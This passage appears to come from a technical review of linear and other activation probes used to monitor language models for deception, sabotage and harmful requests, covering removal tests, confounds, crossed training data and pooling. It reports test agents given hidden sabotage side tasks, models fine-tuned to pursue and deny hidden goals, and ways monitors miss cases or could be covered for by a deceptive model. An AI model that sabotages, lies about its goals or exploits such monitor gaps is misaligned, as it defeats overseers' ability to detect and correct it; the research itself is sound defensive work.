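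Steering along the detection direction after rotating it 15 degrees towards refusal partly corrected the invented answers. On a harder set of questions, this raised refusals from 13% to 60% for plausible-sounding inventions. That test compared it only with no steering, so the rotation may not have helped. In a smaller test on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals, compared with 90% for the rotated one.

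### Removal tests on refusal and sycophancy probes

An independent experiment in 2026 applied all three tests to refusal and sycophancy in four model families. The researcher derived each direction both from the difference of class means and from the weights of a logistic-regression probe. AUROCs on held-out data were generally at least 0.91, and steering changed the behaviour in the expected direction. The results for removal were much less consistent:

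| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Behaviour reduced | Behaviour reduced |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 points | Behaviour reduced |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Behaviour reduced | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

On Mistral, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.49, so it failed as a detector too.

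The researcher attributes this to a confound. If the two classes also differ in formality or length, their difference of means includes that effect, and removing the resulting direction may leave the one that controls the behaviour mostly intact. To correct for this, the researcher *whitened* the difference of means, here by deleting the direction of greatest variation within the classes and then recomputing it. On Gemma 2, removing the whitened direction lowered refusals by 17 percentage points, while removing the original direction had raised them by 3. Whitening slightly weakened the refusal direction in Llama 3 and made no difference for sycophancy.

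The proposed procedure uses the plain difference if its cosine with the whitened difference is at least 0.80, and the whitened difference otherwise. It then removes the chosen direction at every token and accepts that direction only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero. Removal passed this test in 17 of 22 cases. The researcher chose the 0.80 threshold using the same cases, so it may not select the better direction in other models.

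Whitening also assumes that the largest variation within a class is irrelevant to the behaviour. When researchers know the confound, they can cross it with the behaviour instead, which avoids deleting a direction that might matter.

### Splitting a truth probe into sparse features

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) tested whether the parts of a truth probe that contribute to its score also affect the model's answers. The probe was the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The prompts instructed the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. A sparse autoencoder represented each activation as a combination of a few of its 16,384 features, each with its own direction.

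Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how much small changes in them affected the choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 in each ranking shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. They then deleted sets of features and counted how often the answer changed.

| Deleted from the activations | Answers changed |
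|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Deleting the whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model appears to use what the probe reads despite the small overlap. Alignment alone is a poor way to choose features, because even a perfectly aligned feature adds little to the probe's score if it is rarely active. Deleting features chosen by both alignment and activity had almost the same effect as deleting the whole direction.

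The advantage of the shared features also shrank when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe.

Deletion also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Deletion sets a feature to zero instead of its average value, so it may have pushed answers towards "False" regardless of the statement.

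### What a failed removal test leaves open

If removing the direction doesn't change the behaviour, the property may still be present in another direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, considers two units that carry the same variable and a probe that reads only the first. Removing the probe's direction stops the behaviour if later layers use the first unit, but not if they use the second. In both cases, the second unit still carries the variable.

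Jiang tested this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe, which was almost always as accurate as the original. Jiang then kept removing directions and retraining, aiming to continue until no linear probe could beat chance.

On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger subspace eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 3.9% for random subspaces of the same size. The models therefore depended heavily on information that the single-direction test had suggested was irrelevant. In one run, however, a new probe reached only 51.4% accuracy (chance is 50%), and the model still solved the task. This is much better evidence that a model doesn't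 need a linearly readable signal at a particular layer, although it could still use a nonlinear one.

Removing more directions also does more damage. On the third task, counting nested brackets, Jiang removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones eliminated between 31% and 64% of the accuracy above chance. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* warns that removal methods based on probes can leave part of the target behind and, at worst, destroy all the features a task needs. Steering can be just as destructive. When Srivastav steered Qwen strongly towards Chinese on 200 science questions, every response contained Chinese, but none contained a valid answer.

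A random direction is therefore an important control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a fitted direction reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of at least 42 of the 50 responses in each test, but left 19 and 23 derailed, which suggests that disturbing the text is not enough to reduce derailment.

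If removing the monitor's direction doesn't change the model's behavior, that isn't a reason to discard an accurate monitor, because later layers may rebuild the signal even when the test has good controls. The developer should first train a new probe for the same property on the altered activations. If that probe still works, the test hasn't shown whether the model needs the property.

A monitor can also pass the removal test while reading the wrong property. In Jayabahu's game, the probe trained only on allies usually tracked the prescribed answer instead of the truth. The direction for the prescribed answer probably affects what the model writes, so the probe could pass both the steering and removal tests and still rank true and false values backwards when the model is talking to a rival.

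## Broader training data and other alternatives to demixing

A developer can vary a confound independently of the target variable only if someone has identified it. Von Klinski and colleagues could use forced-opposite questions to separate truth from compliance because they already suspected compliance, and choosing better components worked best with labels from the target data. This reliance on prior knowledge is the main argument against building monitors around demixing. A developer could instead improve how the probe combines tokens, add a second detector, or train on a very large and varied dataset, which might weaken even unknown confounds. If these methods make ordinary probes accurate enough, developers will not need to separate the variables explicitly.

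If these alternatives work well, how strongly that counts against demixing depends on why they work. Varied data can cross confounds even when nobody describes it that way.

### A large dataset of falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a *knowing falsehood*, a statement the model believes to be false. The transcripts come from 28 families, including medical questions, tool use and games of deception such as Werewolf. The researchers mostly used falsehoods that contradict the transcript or a well-known fact, so that they would not have to establish what each model believes.

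In most of the families, a user asks about an earlier response, for example "Did you respond truthfully just now?". The earlier response and the reply vary separately:

| Earlier response | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | Truthful |
| Honest | "No" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "No" | Truthful |

This is a crossed design, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two factors. In 39,250 rows, the reply is stock text that appears under both labels, so a linear probe can classify these rows only if the model has already combined the reply with the context before it.

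The researchers weakened other confounds too. Within each family, they removed rows until the number of messages and the length of the reply were nearly unrelated to the label. Models instructed to deceive wrote many of the false replies, but the stored transcripts omit that instruction, so a probe can't learn to detect it as it can in the Goldowsky-Dill recipe.

Variety seems to have mattered less. With 39,000 training rows, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the mean AUROC on a sabotage test by at most 0.005. Since 23 of the 28 families contain all four combinations in the table, using fewer families narrowed the range of topics but kept most of the crossing. This fits the idea that much of the benefit came from crossing. Measuring its contribution would require training a probe on equally many uncrossed rows, such as only those in which the reply stands by the earlier response.

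Increasing the training data from 39,000 rows to the full training set raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and model, but by no more than 0.026 in 11 of them.

The way the training data is built leaves one confound. False replies nearly always conflict with the transcript or with common knowledge, so a probe could learn to detect that conflict instead of the model's disbelief.

### Detecting sabotage

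In the sabotage tests, an agent used tools to complete an ordinary task. In some runs its system prompt also gave it a hidden side task, such as sending $5,000 to a particular account. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They scored the transcript once with the reply "No" and once with "Yes", and used the difference as the monitor's score.

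This subtraction does some demixing of its own. Let $p$ be +1 if the agent has misbehaved and −1 if it hasn't, and let $q$ be +1 for a denial and −1 for an admission. If the probe is linear, its average score has the form

$$\beta p + \alpha q + \gamma pq$$

apart from a constant. Subtracting the score for an admission from the score for a denial leaves $2\alpha + 2\gamma p$. The direct effect of the agent's conduct cancels, along with anything else in the transcript that affects both scores equally. The part that still varies is the interaction, which indicates whether the denial is false.

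On Qwen3.5 397B, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, which covers tasks such as payments and spam filtering, and 0.980 on BashArena, which covers system administration. The best text monitors, which were given the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt, reached 0.977 and 0.976.

Every act of sabotage followed an instruction, so the probes might have detected the instruction. But the negative cases include steps that the agent took under the same instruction before starting the side task. On SHADE-Arena, these made up 5,875 of the 16,896 negative steps, and the other 11,021 came from honest runs. A detector of the instruction alone would tie on the former and win on the latter, for an AUROC of

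$$\frac{11{,}021 + 0.5 \times 5{,}875}{16{,}896} \approx 0.83$$

The probes did much better than that. Timing may have helped them somewhat, since sabotage comes later in a run. The tests also contain no spontaneous sabotage, which is the harder case for most of the deception probes described earlier.

A linear probe was good enough for some models but not others. The table shows the share of steps from the start of the side task onward that were flagged on SHADE-Arena, at a 1% false-positive rate.

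| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over six layers | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| Small neural network, averaged over six layers | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Covariance of activations across tokens | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Small transformer | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The first two probes read a single token, while the other two read the whole final exchange, so the latter's advantage on Kimi K3 could come from the extra tokens or from their nonlinearity. If nonlinearity is the cause, a demixed linear decoder would share the linear probe's weakness. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they scored, so a monitor in use might not keep to the 1% rate.

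### Falsehoods that the transcript can't reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases where the same words could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. These tests help show whether the probes detect more than a conflict with the transcript.

The experiment used eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The honest cases were a version's denials of goals it did not have. The transformer probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.91.

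One version promoted a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer. Denying this goal was therefore a lie to enterprise customers but true for free-tier users. At a threshold with a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the free-tier ones. However, it ranked free-tier denials of this goal above denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.745, while a probe that detected only lies should have scored near 0.5. The probe may therefore respond partly to the subject of the question.

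Another test used answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions. All four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the honest answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 questions, so honesty may be confounded with topic. With thresholds fixed on the training data, the linear probe caught 17% of Kimi K3's false answers, while the transformer and covariance probes caught all of them.

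These results make it unlikely that the probes detect only a conflict with the transcript, but the varied training data may not be the main reason they work. The researchers also tried a baseline with no training, in which they asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". On the hidden goals, the baseline's median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. At a 2% false-positive rate, the baseline caught a median of 39% of lies and the probe 40%, so much of the success seems to come from asking the question.

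Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on answers about which country a city is in, and its median AUROC on seven of the hidden goals was 0.75. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new, larger dataset had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The larger dataset and several other differences between the studies therefore together added at most roughly 0.11 for a linear probe. The transformer probe reached 0.94.

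### Longer prompts and better pooling

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the monitors that Google runs on Gemini. Their training data paired attacks with harmless security questions that resemble them, such as how a 2017 data breach worked, and included both harmful and harmless multi-turn conversations. These data crossed harmfulness with the most obvious confounds, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the subject of cybersecurity or the number of turns.

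The training data contained no very long prompts, but some test prompts contained an attack hidden in up to a million tokens of code. Averaging scores over that many tokens dilutes the signal. If 200 tokens each score 10 points higher, the average rises by 2 over 1,000 tokens but by only about 0.002 over 900,000. Kramár and colleagues instead computed an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and took the highest result. The table compares this design with others.

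| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention within windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Taking the highest local score from a linear probe caught the attacks but raised many false alarms, presumably because a long prompt offers more chances for a high score. Training on long prompts worked about as well as the window design but required 22 times the resources.

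Length varied too little in the original training data for any decomposition of those data to isolate its effect. It was not confounded with harmfulness, and the result here did not come from crossing the variables. Pooling and demixing are compatible, since a demixed decoder could supply the token scores that a window then combines.

Even with crossing and pooling combined, the window design missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included multi-turn attacks.

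### Asking a question before probing

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared three kinds of probe on a version of GPT-4o. A raw probe read the model's activations at the last token of a passage. A *prompted probe* did the same after a question was added, such as whether the passage contains violence. The third kind used sparse autoencoder features, taking each feature's highest value across the passage and keeping the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes.

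The prompted probe generally needed the fewest labelled examples on harassment, violence, sentiment and false answers to factual questions. With plenty of examples, the sparse-autoencoder probe was about as good, and combining the two added little.

The researchers also trained harassment and violence probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained them on single messages and tested them on conversations. Relative to its accuracy on familiar data, the prompted probe transferred at least as well as the raw probe in all four comparisons. The sparse-autoencoder probe transferred worse than the raw probe in two of them.

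The training data for these transfer tests contained only one language or one format, so the prompted probe's advantage didn't come from crossing. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather evidence about the property at the last token. This would strengthen the target signal relative to other variables, but it wouldn't remove a confound from the labels. If every harassing passage in the training set were also informal, a prompted probe could still learn to detect informality. One can combine the two methods by training a prompted probe on crossed examples, which is close to what Hollinsworth and colleagues did.

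Asking the model a question also carries a risk that reading its activations without one does not. Tillman and Mossing warn that the question could lead a deceptive model to cover for unsafe outputs.

### Target examples and second detectors

For their high-stakes probes, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 examples with varied subjects, users and tones. They then trained a classifier using only which words occurred in each example, and discarded the examples it classified most confidently. This partial form of crossing weakens the link between vocabulary and label without requiring a list of suspicious words. It didn't fully work, since the probe still flagged a sentence about a food delivery that came through an emergency exit.

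Adding a few examples from the target setting helped more. The mean AUROC on six outside datasets rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 labelled examples and to above 0.97 with 256, which was better than a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. If a property is easy to find in real conversations, labelling 256 examples is probably simpler than designing a crossed dataset, but confirmed cases of deception are much harder to collect.

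Both this study and the one on Gemini also tested sending uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that referring 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide and overlapped. McKenzie and colleagues improved their results even when the second model was weaker than the probe.

A second detector can correct a confounded probe's errors only on the cases it receives. In the first worked example of confounding, the probe misclassified two responses, which scored 9 and 1 against a threshold of 5. A second detector that received only responses scoring between 3 and 7 would miss both. The developer should therefore also send it a random sample of the cases that the probe classifies confidently.

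### Comparing the costs

A demixed decoder takes the same compute to run as any other linear probe, because it is just another set of weights. For an activation with 8,192 entries, it needs 8,192 multiplications per token. The table shows how much more each approach requires than a linear probe trained on confounded data.

| Approach | Extra data | Extra computation in use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on crossed data, or dPCA | Examples of every combination | None |
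| Attention within windows | None | Very little |
| Prompted probe | None, and often fewer labels | Another pass over the text, plus a short question for each property |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | About 144 billion unlabelled tokens | About 1,000 weighted sums per token |
| Large falsehood dataset | 163,016 labelled transcripts | A follow-up question with two replies at each step |
| Second detector | None | A language model on some of the cases |

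Crossing therefore requires more data work than computation, because the developer has to label the confounds as well as the property. Broad datasets also require data work. Hollinsworth and colleagues generated 455,899 rows to obtain their final 163,016, and had four language models check more than 300,000 of the generated rows.

Examples of rare combinations are easy to add when the label depends only on the text, since another model can write the missing replies, but adding them takes a lot of work when the label depends on what the monitored model believes or chooses to do. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question just to establish what the model believed.

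Refitting a monitor after a model update takes little work if the old labels still apply, but much more if it requires new examples of spontaneous deception from the updated model. Training pressure on a model can also change what its probes measure, and nobody has shown that demixing prevents this.
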